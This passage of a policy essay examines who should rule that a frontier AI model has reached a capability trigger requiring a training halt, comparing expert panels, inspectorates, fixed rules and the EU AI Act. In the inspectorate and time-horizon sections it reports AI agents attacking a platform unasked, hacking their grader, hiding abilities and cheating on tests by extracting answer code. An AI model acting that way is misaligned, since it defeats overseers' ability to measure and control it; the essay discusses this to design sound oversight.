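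Even the question "can the model do X?" involves some of this judgment if the panel must answer yes or no, because its members must decide how much evidence is enough. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. A panel can largely avoid it by reporting a probability and letting someone else decide what probability justifies a halt.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held with experts from several industries. The participants accepted that thresholds are "laden with value judgements", and the paper warns that numbers can conceal those judgements. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets that standard, but they cannot measure how low the failure rate must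 be to count as safe enough.

### What experts thought in 2024

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about setting thresholds and checking whether a system has exceeded them. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean rating |
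|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds them | 1.28 |
| State actors should verify this | 0.89 |
| AI companies should verify this | 0.79 |

The respondents wanted a broad group to set the limits and accredited outsiders to check the results, which fits the division between risk judgment and technical finding. They were less sure that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses. That statement averaged 0.50, and respondents disagreed more about only one other statement. Support was stronger, at 0.93, for using "red lines", which the survey defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards a developer adds.

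The survey is weak evidence for making a scientific panel the deciding body. It did not list an international scientific panel among the possible verifiers, and the UN panel did not exist at the time. About two thirds of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. Opinions may also have changed since 2024, as models have become much more capable.

### How much the wording can settle

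Defenders of a ruling panel can reply that states could settle the risk judgment in advance. The agreement could name the capability, the tests and the pass mark, and require the panel to find that the trigger has been reached whenever it puts the probability that a model meets the mark at 10% or more. Governments would choose the balance between false alarms and misses before they knew whose model would be assessed first, and the panel would only have to estimate the probability.

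A scientific panel works best when the trigger is a number, and less well for the abilities that states most want to catch, which are hard to describe exactly. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. One would forbid AI systems that "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and another covers autonomous cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses". A panel applying these red lines would have to decide what counts as substantial or serious, and so would set part of the limit itself.

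Drafters could replace "substantially" with a score on a fixed test, but a fixed test becomes outdated. Developers may train on similar tasks, and new tools may draw out abilities that the test's writers did not anticipate. Somebody would then have to choose between applying the outdated test exactly as written and interpreting it according to its purpose. The panel could make technical changes, such as replacing leaked tasks with others of equal difficulty, while the states would decide on any changes to the pass mark or the required probability.

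A scientific panel is better suited to applying a trigger that depends only on what a model can do. If the trigger also depends on whether safeguards are adequate, the panel has to judge the remaining risk, and "adequate" has no technical definition. However, a red line based on capability alone would halt some models that their developers could have made safe enough.

An agreement written in advance cannot fully anticipate the circumstances of a halt. For example, if a state outside the agreement already has a similar model, halting may prevent less harm and carry more military risk. The panel could still make the final decision on whether the model has the capability, while a political body decides the scope of the halt.

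### Appointment and conflicts of interest

Most people with direct experience of frontier models work for the companies that make them. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations report. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, and that industry also funds much of the research done elsewhere. A ban on everyone with industry ties would therefore exclude many of the people best able to judge a test.

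Capping the number of experts with industry ties is a milder remedy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would allow up to three in each working group. That seems reasonable for drafting a report, but three votes could decide a close ruling. A ruling panel could hear industry experts as witnesses without giving them votes. It would also need a recusal rule covering ties to the tested developer and to its competitors, which might gain from a halt. The UN General Assembly resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but has no rule on when they must step aside.

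Disclosure has not satisfied everyone. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report leaves open how the panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Inquirer reported that the Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" the members were chosen and said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. This panel has no decision-making power, so the administration would presumably object more strongly to one that could trigger a halt.

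A second panel to hear appeals would be hard to staff because the existing bodies already share people. Bengio leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, and at least two other members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report.

The UN panel's findings need no UN approval, so no government can veto them. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summaries of reports, and Oweke notes that agreement has become harder to reach. States can still influence the UN panel indirectly. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, and the panel relies partly on voluntary contributions, which have so far come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. A panel that ruled on capability triggers would be safer from this influence if it had guaranteed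 funding and its members served single long terms, so that they would not need a government's support for reappointment. Neither measure would stop a frontier state from withholding a model from the panel.

### The 40-task result before a panel

In the earlier example, the developer counted 18 successes in 40, its home state's institute 19 and the rival state's institute 23. Suppose a panel of nine must estimate the probability that the model's true success rate is at least the required 50%. Before seeing any results, each member considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely.

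Five members suspect that the rival's testers gave the model forbidden hints, so they count only the other two tests. Those tests had 37 successes in 80 attempts, and the five estimate the probability at about 25%. One member trusts all three tests, which had 60 successes in 120 attempts, and estimates exactly 50%. The remaining three think the rival's testers used better tools and that the other tests missed part of the model's ability. They count only the rival's test, which had 23 successes in 40 attempts, and estimate about 83%.

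The nine estimates average 47%. Whether that is enough for the panel to find that the trigger has been reached depends on the probability the trigger requires and on how the panel combines its members' views.

| Probability required | Members whose estimate is high enough | Majority vote | Average of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 of 9 | Reached | Reached |
| 40% | 4 of 9 | Not reached | Reached |
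| 75% | 3 of 9 | Not reached | Not reached |

The voting method changes the finding here if states require 40%, but not if they require 10% or 75%. An average takes account of how confident the members are, but it also rewards exaggeration. If three of the five doubters said 0% instead of 25%, the average would fall to 39% and the finding would change. A majority vote, which gives the same result as taking the middle estimate, resists this because a doubter votes the same way at 0% as at 25%.

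If any finding required six votes, the panel would deadlock at 40%, with five members on one side and four on the other. A default would then apply. The states would have to write that default into the agreement, since it reflects how they weigh a missed trigger against a false alarm.

Before voting, the panel should look into why its members disagree about what happened in the rival's test. It may be able to tell from the test's records whether anyone gave hints. If nobody did, and the trigger allows any available tools, the five doubters no longer have their reason for ignoring the test. The panel could also order a new test with the same tools on 160 fresh tasks. If the model solved 88 of them, or 55%, that result alone would put the probability that the trigger has been reached at about 90%. Writing and running the new test would take time, so the agreement would have to specify whether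 training continues in the meantime.

Members who still disagreed could publish a dissent, as the advisers to the International AI Safety Report can. A dissent adds information, but if the panel has issued a ruling rather than an assessment, it also gives the losing state an argument for refusing to comply. Suppressing dissent would be worse, since a leaked disagreement would make the panel look dishonest. The panel could publish all nine estimates with reasons but without names. That would give members some protection from pressure at home, though outsiders could no longer check whether the estimates correlated with nationality.

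## An international inspectorate as the deciding body

None of the nine panel members had seen the rival institute's test, and they disagreed mainly about whether its testers had given the model forbidden hints. An inspectorate would have run the test itself. It is a permanent agency with its own staff and testing equipment, and a right to enter the places where companies train AI models. Because inspectors produce the evidence rather than judge what others supply, they know which tools the model had and what went wrong during the test. A panel with its own testers and a right of entry would in effect be an inspectorate.

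Inspectors would need a right of entry mainly because outsiders can see so little. The New Indian Express opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because other states could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a more capable model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Even a state that detected a large training run could not tell what the model had learned to do.

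### What inspectors need

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic set out for outside evaluators in October 2026: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes noticing when a test fails because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. These conditions are sensible for somebody who writes reports, but an agency whose findings can stop training needs stronger ones, beginning with access that a company cannot withdraw. Its inspectors would have to run unreleased models without the safeguards that make a public version refuse dangerous requests, and for long enough to try several sets of tools.

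The inspectors also need secure premises. If they test the model at the developer's site on its computers, the developer could record test tasks that are meant to stay secret. If they take a copy to their own laboratory, it could be stolen from there as well. A locked room in the developer's data centre, with machines that only the inspectors control and no outside connection, would reduce both risks.

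The room must also prevent the model from escaping. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked, and also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. A model that hacked its grader could lower its own score, and the inspectors could then miss that it had reached the trigger.

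Rival states must be willing to accept the inspectorate's staff. A team could include inspectors from the United States, China and at least one country with no frontier developer, so that no government has to rely on its rival's account of a test. States would probably insist on the right to reject individual inspectors. The agreement should limit how often they can use this right, since a state that could reject everyone would have a veto.

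Inspectors also need the right to test during training, on a fixed schedule. Suppose they begin a test every 28 days, each test takes a week, and the agency issues its finding a day later. The agency would then catch a model between 8 and 36 days after it reaches the trigger, depending on how soon the next test begins, with an average delay of 22 days. Testing every 14 days would cut the average to 15 days but double the work.

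A named officer should sign each finding. The MIRI draft doesn't provide for one, which makes it hard to tell when a decision has been made or whom to question about it. The officer should also sign findings that a model has not reached the trigger, so that nobody mistakes an unfinished test for clearance. One person is easier to threaten or bribe than a committee, so the officer would need a deputy from another country and a single long term in office.

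### Whether the testers should rule

An inspectorate could make the finding itself or pass its results to a separate board. The case for a board is that testers are poor judges of their own work. Without one, if a developer complained that the inspectors had used faulty tasks, an officer from the same agency would have to decide whether colleagues had made a mistake. An agency that has spent years building a test may also be slow to admit that the test is out of date.

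However, much of what testers learn is never written down. They may have watched a model fail 20 tasks because of the same trivial software fault, which suggests that its score understates its ability. A board that sees only the score would miss this unless it questioned the testers.

Separation also takes time. In the schedule above, the officer signs on day 8, counting from the start of the test. If a board decides instead, and needs two days to read the file, five to hear the testers and the developer, and one to vote, the finding comes on day 15. If the board asks for another week of testing and then repeats these steps, the finding comes on day 30. That delay is hard to justify for a model that passes or fails by a wide margin.

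The agency could save time by separating testing from review internally. One team would run the test, and a reviewer who took no part in it would have a day to check the records before the officer signed. Only disputed findings would go to an outside board. This would catch simple mistakes without adding a week to every case, but the reviewer would not be fully independent, since the agency would employ both the reviewer and the testers.

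### Three proposals from 2026

Three prominent proposals in 2026 would give outsiders some of an inspectorate's powers. None would let them make a trigger finding.

Amodei's September essay calls for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. Anthropic voluntarily committed to this, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other frontier companies. He admits that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

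The arrangement began in October with six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

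These terms go further than those of METR's earlier work, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. The companies had no editorial control over METR's public report, but METR needed their approval to disclose non-public evidence.

METR can tell the public that a model looks dangerous, but it cannot stop the training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legislation with embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors. Somebody would have to decide when a company had reached such a limit, which is close to declaring that a capability trigger has been reached.

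His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a stronger power. The Decoder reports that he wanted qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency that could block or withdraw models whose risk was unacceptable. That agency would be national, and blocking a model's release does not stop its developer from training the next one.

In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a different plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. He bases it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved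 reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

The body would also decide which models count as "Frontier-class", using benchmarks it would set and regularly update. These decisions would be official capability findings, but their effect would be to bring a model under review. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not specify who would decide this or whether a developer could refuse. The heads of Microsoft, Block and Box endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body to be running before the end of the year.

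The third proposal is for a body that would be international from the start. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for it on 13 October in an open letter about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would set containment standards, which are rules for keeping such systems away from outside networks, and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Arab48 (2026) adds that developers would have to report containment failures, but the proposal does not itself give the body legal power over developers.

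An incident register records what a model has already done, perhaps on somebody else's computers. It could give inspectors a reason to test a model early, but a model can reach a trigger without causing any incident. An incident may also reveal more about the developer than about the model. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some of the recent breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures. If he is right, a register would still help companies fix their test environments, but it would be weak evidence that a model had reached a trigger.

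| Proposal | Source of access | Testing during training | Power after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Company's commitment; later, he hopes, law | Yes, including the training process | Report and publish |
| Hassabis's standards body | Voluntary; later a condition of entering the US market | No, review comes before release | Keep the model off the US market; perhaps coordinate a slowdown |
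| Scientists' letter | Left to consultation with governments | Not among the body's stated tasks | Record the incident and set standards |

### Secrets, host states and industry influence

Developers fear that inspectors will leak their methods. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, CNA reports, and talks have stalled because valuable trade secrets can also be evidence of risk. An international team would make the problem worse. Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and tighter limits on China's access to chips, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, so he would presumably be reluctant to admit a Chinese inspector to an American data centre.

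Counting solved tasks requires access to fewer secrets than auditing a whole company. Inspectors could leave with only the scores and test records, without learning how the developer trained the model. If they suspected the model of hiding an ability, they would also have to look inside it. An agreement could reserve those checks for suspicious results and assign them to a smaller team. Some risk of leaks would remain, and states would have to decide whether to accept it.

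Inspectors also depend on the cooperation of the state where they work. In 2026 the US government asked American developers not to give the UK AI Security Institute early access to new models. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The US government had reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cites The Telegraph. Since one request could shut out a close ally, inspectors from a rival state could hardly rely on the host government's goodwill for access.

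A treaty could treat a state's refusal to admit inspectors as a finding that the model has reached the trigger, so the state would gain nothing under the agreement by refusing. It could still ignore the resulting halt order, but the other states would know within days that it had refused, which is sooner than they could learn much about the model from outside.

Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, argues in a 2026 Arab News column that Hassabis's plan would give AI companies too much influence over how the body is run, financed and organised. She writes that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. She also asks who would select Amodei's embedded evaluators, a choice the companies currently make. The economist George Stigler argued more generally about 50 years ago that an industry tends to acquire control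 of its own regulation, according to The New Indian Express.

Hassabis would use industry money because testers need expensive computers and salaries that can compete with those at AI companies. His board would include independent experts, and federal oversight would limit the companies' control. Those safeguards may be adequate for a national standards body, but they do little for other countries. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval and notes that China has called for a global organisation open to all countries.

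States could fund the inspectorate without giving companies control of the money by charging a compulsory fee on large training runs and paying it into a common fund. The inspectorate could choose its own staff. Inspectors might still be lenient with a company they hoped to join, so their contracts should bar them from working for a developer for some years after they leave.

Staff numbers may be a harder problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". An inspectorate that only tests for a few capabilities has a narrower job, but six inspectors at each of the twelve leading companies that Miailhe counts would still mean 72 people, not including staff to write new tasks or cover for leave.

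### The 40-task result with a retest

In the running example, the rival state's institute counted 23 successes in 40, while the other two testers fell just short of the required 20. An inspectorate would first check whether the rival's tools explain the difference.

Suppose the inspectorate keeps a reserve of 160 sealed tasks of equal difficulty, so nobody has to write new ones during a dispute. The inspectors run the model on every task once with the developer's tools and once with the rival's, starting afresh each time.

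| | Solved with rival's tools | Failed with rival's tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with developer's tools | 62 | 12 | 74 |
| Failed with developer's tools | 29 | 57 | 86 |
| Total | 91 | 69 | 160 |

The tools gave different results on 41 tasks, and the rival's tools did better on 29 of them. If the choice of tools made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Hints are therefore not needed to explain the rival's higher score.

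The 91 successes in 160 give a probability of about 96% that the model meets the 50% mark, calculated by the same method as the panel's estimates. That is slightly too high because it uses the better of two noisy scores. The 74 successes with the developer's tools give only about 17%. With a 75% requirement, the officer can sign a finding that the model has reached the trigger if the agreement counts any available tools, but would have to find that it has not if the agreement counts only the developer's own. Retesting cannot settle which tools should count, so the drafters have to decide.

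The officer's power to order retests also needs a limit. In a 160-task test with one set of tools and a pass mark of 80, a model with a true success rate of 45% causes a false alarm about 12% of the time, compared with 32% in the 40-task test. A model with a true rate of 55% is missed about 9% of the time, compared with 21%. But an officer who wanted a halt could keep testing until one result reached the mark. With three attempts, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 31%. An officer who wanted to avoid a halt could keep testing until one result fell below the mark, which would raise the chance of a miss to about 24% over three attempts. To prevent both, the agreement should fix the number of retests before anyone sees a score and require the officer to combine all the results.

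## Automatic rules and discretionary judgment

In the last example the officer's finding depended on whose tools counted. A self-executing rule would settle such questions in advance, so that a stated test result brings about the halt with no further decision. Nobody votes after the result, so nobody can win a delay by stalling a vote. For the 40-task test, the rule might have these parts:

- **Named test:** 40 sealed tasks drawn from an agreed collection.
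- **Named tester:** the international inspectorate.
- **Number:** 20 successes or more.
- **Date of effect:** training stops 24 hours after the tester certifies the score.

### The discretion that remains

Even when a rule names a test, someone has to decide which version counts. If tasks leak, someone must judge whether their replacements are equally hard. A test can also have several official sets of tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a headline score of 7.8% for the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, but 13.3% on the public games. A rule that named only "ARC-AGI-3" would leave the tester to choose which score counts.

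The tester must also certify the score. If a model solves 19 tasks and its run on another crashes, whoever decides whether to repeat that run in effect decides whether the trigger has been reached. The developer may have some control over certification too. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. If a halt took effect on publication, a developer with that right of approval could delay the halt by withholding approval.

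The score depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the ability. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, compares the newer model GPT-6 Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons before acting. With the same testing software, Astra scored 17.5% on the "low" setting and 62.7% on "max". It scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", which is higher than on "low", so the drafters could not assume that each higher setting gives a higher score.

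Setting a date of effect requires deciding which model has to stop. If a test takes a week and training continues meanwhile, the developer may claim that the inspectors tested an older model. Somebody then has to decide whether the two count as the same model under the rule.

These questions are narrower than whether a model is dangerous, and careful drafters can answer many of them in advance. Technicians decide the rest, and their choices attract less attention than a vote by states and may be easier to influence quietly.

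### Error rates with 40 and 400 tasks

Even with every choice settled, luck can still decide a single test. For a model with a true success rate of 45%, the 32% chance of a false alarm is the sum of the chances of every count from 20 to 40:

P(20 or more) = Σₖ₌₂₀⁴⁰ C(40, *k*) × 0.45ᵏ × 0.55⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.32

Here C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tasks the model solves. For a model with a true rate of 55%, the chance of a miss is about 0.21, given by the same sum taken from 0 to 19 with 0.55 and 0.45 swapped. False alarms are more likely than misses because a score of exactly 20 causes a halt.

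| True success rate | Possible error | 40 tasks, halt at 20 | 400 tasks, halt at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | False alarm | 32% | 2.5% |
| 48% | False alarm | 46% | 23% |
| 50% | Miss | 44% | 48% |
| 52% | Miss | 34% | 20% |
| 55% | Miss | 21% | 2% |

With ten times as many tasks, both errors become more than ten times rarer for models five percentage points from the threshold. For models two points away, the larger test is still wrong at least a fifth of the time. For a model exactly at 50%, the larger test misses slightly more often than the smaller one, because a count exactly on the pass mark is less likely.

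If states fear misses more than false alarms, they could lower the pass mark. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin when capability tests guide a compute limit, because such tests are imprecise. In the 40-task test, halting at 17 successes would cut the chance of missing a model with a true success rate of 55% from 21% to about 4%, but it would raise the chance of halting a model with a true rate of 45% from 32% to about 68%.

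If the model's true success rates were those in the inspectorate's retest, about 46% with the developer's tools and 57% with the rival's, a 400-task test would cause a halt about 7% of the time with the developer's tools and more than 99% of the time with the rival's. Chance would have so little effect on the finding that whoever chose the tools would almost decide it.

### Three time horizons for one model

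METR mainly measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

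Suppose an agreement required a halt at a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week.

| How the tester scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Halt at 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

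Under a rule that specified METR's standard method, the result would have been 11.3 hours, and training would have continued. That method is reasonable for measuring honest work, since finding an answer key does not show that a model can do the task. But the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. A developer would also have less reason to stop its model from cheating if doing so could raise the score and halt training. If the trigger were about hacking, the cheating itself could be evidence of the ability.

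METR considered none of the three estimates robust, so it relied instead on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It also judged that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

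So METR's judgment and the fixed rule would both have led to the conclusion that Sol had not reached the trigger, but for different reasons. METR could set aside a measurement it did not trust, whereas the rule would have required the tester to use it. METR's judgment also has a weakness, because some of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was judging.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

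The Astra scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents a test to a model and manages its memory and tools. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved, and its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With that harness, Astra's best score was 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000.

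ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general. But if an agreement had used such a test with a pass mark of 90%, whether training stopped would have depended on the choice of harness. ARC Prize did not say it would begin reporting both harnesses until it published the Astra results, so drafters working earlier would probably have named the official harness of the time. Under that rule, Astra would have scored 62.7% and training would not have had to stop.

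There was already evidence that the harness affected scores. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI uses the higher-scoring settings in its own products, so they are a closer guide to what a user can get from the model. Using the same harness for every developer is better for comparing models, but a capability trigger concerns what one model can do.

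The score a developer prefers would also depend on how it is used. OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives the 99.9% figure, which helps to sell the model. If a high score stopped training, the company would have good reason to argue for the Standard harness, and it could do so honestly. Other people may confuse the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the different harnesses.

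Setting the trigger at "human level" would not avoid the problem. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game environment, but the benchmark's score also depends on how many moves a player needs. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. Astra's score with the Standard harness is above that average but far below 100%.

Drafters could write the rule to use the highest score from any approved harness. Astra would then have reached the 90% mark, but only if someone had approved the Provider Adapter in time. That decision would be open to dispute, and a developer facing a halt would have a strong incentive to prolong the dispute.

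### Rules versus standards

Legal theorists call the two approaches rules and standards. A fixed speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), the American legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides what it requires afterwards.

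For a capability trigger, the argument for a rule runs as follows:

1. If drafters choose the test and the pass mark beforehand, nobody has to choose them after a worrying result.
2. A halt can therefore begin sooner.
3. Before the test, the parties know less about whose developer will suffer, so they are more likely to choose fairly.
4. After the result there is no vote left to block or delay.
5. A rule is therefore better where delay is dangerous and some of the parties would gain from it.

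Steps 1 and 2 hold if the test works as planned. Step 3 is less certain, because frontier states know roughly which companies lead and can bargain for a test on which their own models do badly. Step 4 is true of the vote but not of the whole procedure, since a state can still withhold the model or dispute the certification.

The argument for a standard is that fixed tests go out of date, sometimes quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and two models later Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. Someone applying a standard can account for a better harness or a new kind of cheating. But people can dispute any question the standard leaves open, and training may continue while they do.

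Kaplow adds that a rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work each time somebody applies it, so rules save work overall when similar cases recur often. Routine tests would be common, even though an agreement might halt training only once or twice. Monthly tests of one model at each of the twelve leading companies that Miailhe counts would produce 144 results a year. Most would probably be far from the threshold, and a rule could settle them with little work, leaving the few close results for judgment.

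The balance between rules and judgment can also change over time. *AI risk thresholds*, a proposal by the Centre for Future Generations for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, recommends starting with thresholds described in words and set by expert consensus. Experts would later refine them into numbers where possible. The proposal cites radiology and food safety as fields that set interim limits this way when data are scarce. This is sensible while tests are poor, but the first dispute over whether a threshold has been reached might arise before experts have set the numbers.

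Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts do not agree on what these are. If a halt depended on such a vague phrase, a developer and a rival state could each claim that its own method qualified.

### How the EU AI Act combines them

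The European Union's AI Act uses a rule for the obvious cases and a standard for the rest. It has a special class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model as part of the class.

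Under *Article 52* of the same text, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Providers plan their computation in advance, so the notification can be due before training ends. A provider that crosses the compute threshold can contest the classification by arguing that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks. It must substantiate the argument, and its duties continue while the Commission considers it.

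A model trained with less computation can still be dangerous, so the Act also provides for a scientific panel. *Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires its members to be independent of every AI provider and to take instructions from no one. The Commission chose 60 experts for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class.

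The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to investigate, ask for information or take other measures. It can also close the alert. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the two weeks begin only when the alert is complete.

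| Step | Who acts | Rule or judgment | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Nobody has to decide | Rule | Immediate |
| Notification | Provider | Duty under a rule | Two weeks |
| Rebuttal | Provider argues, Commission decides | Judgment | Provider submits it with the notification; no deadline in Article 52 for the Commission |
| Qualified alert | Majority of the panel | Judgment | None |
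| Response to the alert | AI Office | Judgment | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Designation | Commission, with or without an alert | Judgment, using criteria in an annex | None |
| Reassessment of a designation | Commission, at the provider's request | Judgment | Provider must wait at least six months and give new reasons |

The compute presumption is fast and hard to block, but it is the part most likely to go out of date. The Commission can therefore amend the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this power as a model for revising compute limits quickly. The route through the panel can catch a small, capable model, but each step is optional. The panel may send an alert, the Commission may investigate, and it may then designate the model. If either body decides not to act, the model can stay outside the class.

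The panel also depends on the AI Office for evidence. A panel member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel to ask the Office to obtain documents from a provider. The Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

Once a model is designated, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but it can continue training. Because a false alarm leads only to extra tests and paperwork, the EU can act on weak evidence and use a crude presumption. If the same presumption triggered a halt, a false alarm would do much more harm, and drafters would need better evidence or a quick way to correct mistakes.

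Little is known yet about how well the discretionary steps work. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The scientific panel has since contributed questions to requests that asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models breaching containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the members were still discussing the scope of their initial work, and it mentions no qualified alert.

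### A provisional halt

In a halt agreement, the quick way to correct mistakes could be a provisional halt, which begins automatically and lapses unless a deciding body confirms it. The MIRI draft treats emergency changes to its thresholds in a similar way, with 30 days for confirmation. For a test result, the procedure might take 14 days:

1. The inspectorate certifies that the model has reached the pass mark. The developer saves a copy of the model and stops training within 24 hours.
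2. By day 10, the inspectors run 400 fresh tasks with approved tools. The developer can submit objections, but these do not suspend the halt.
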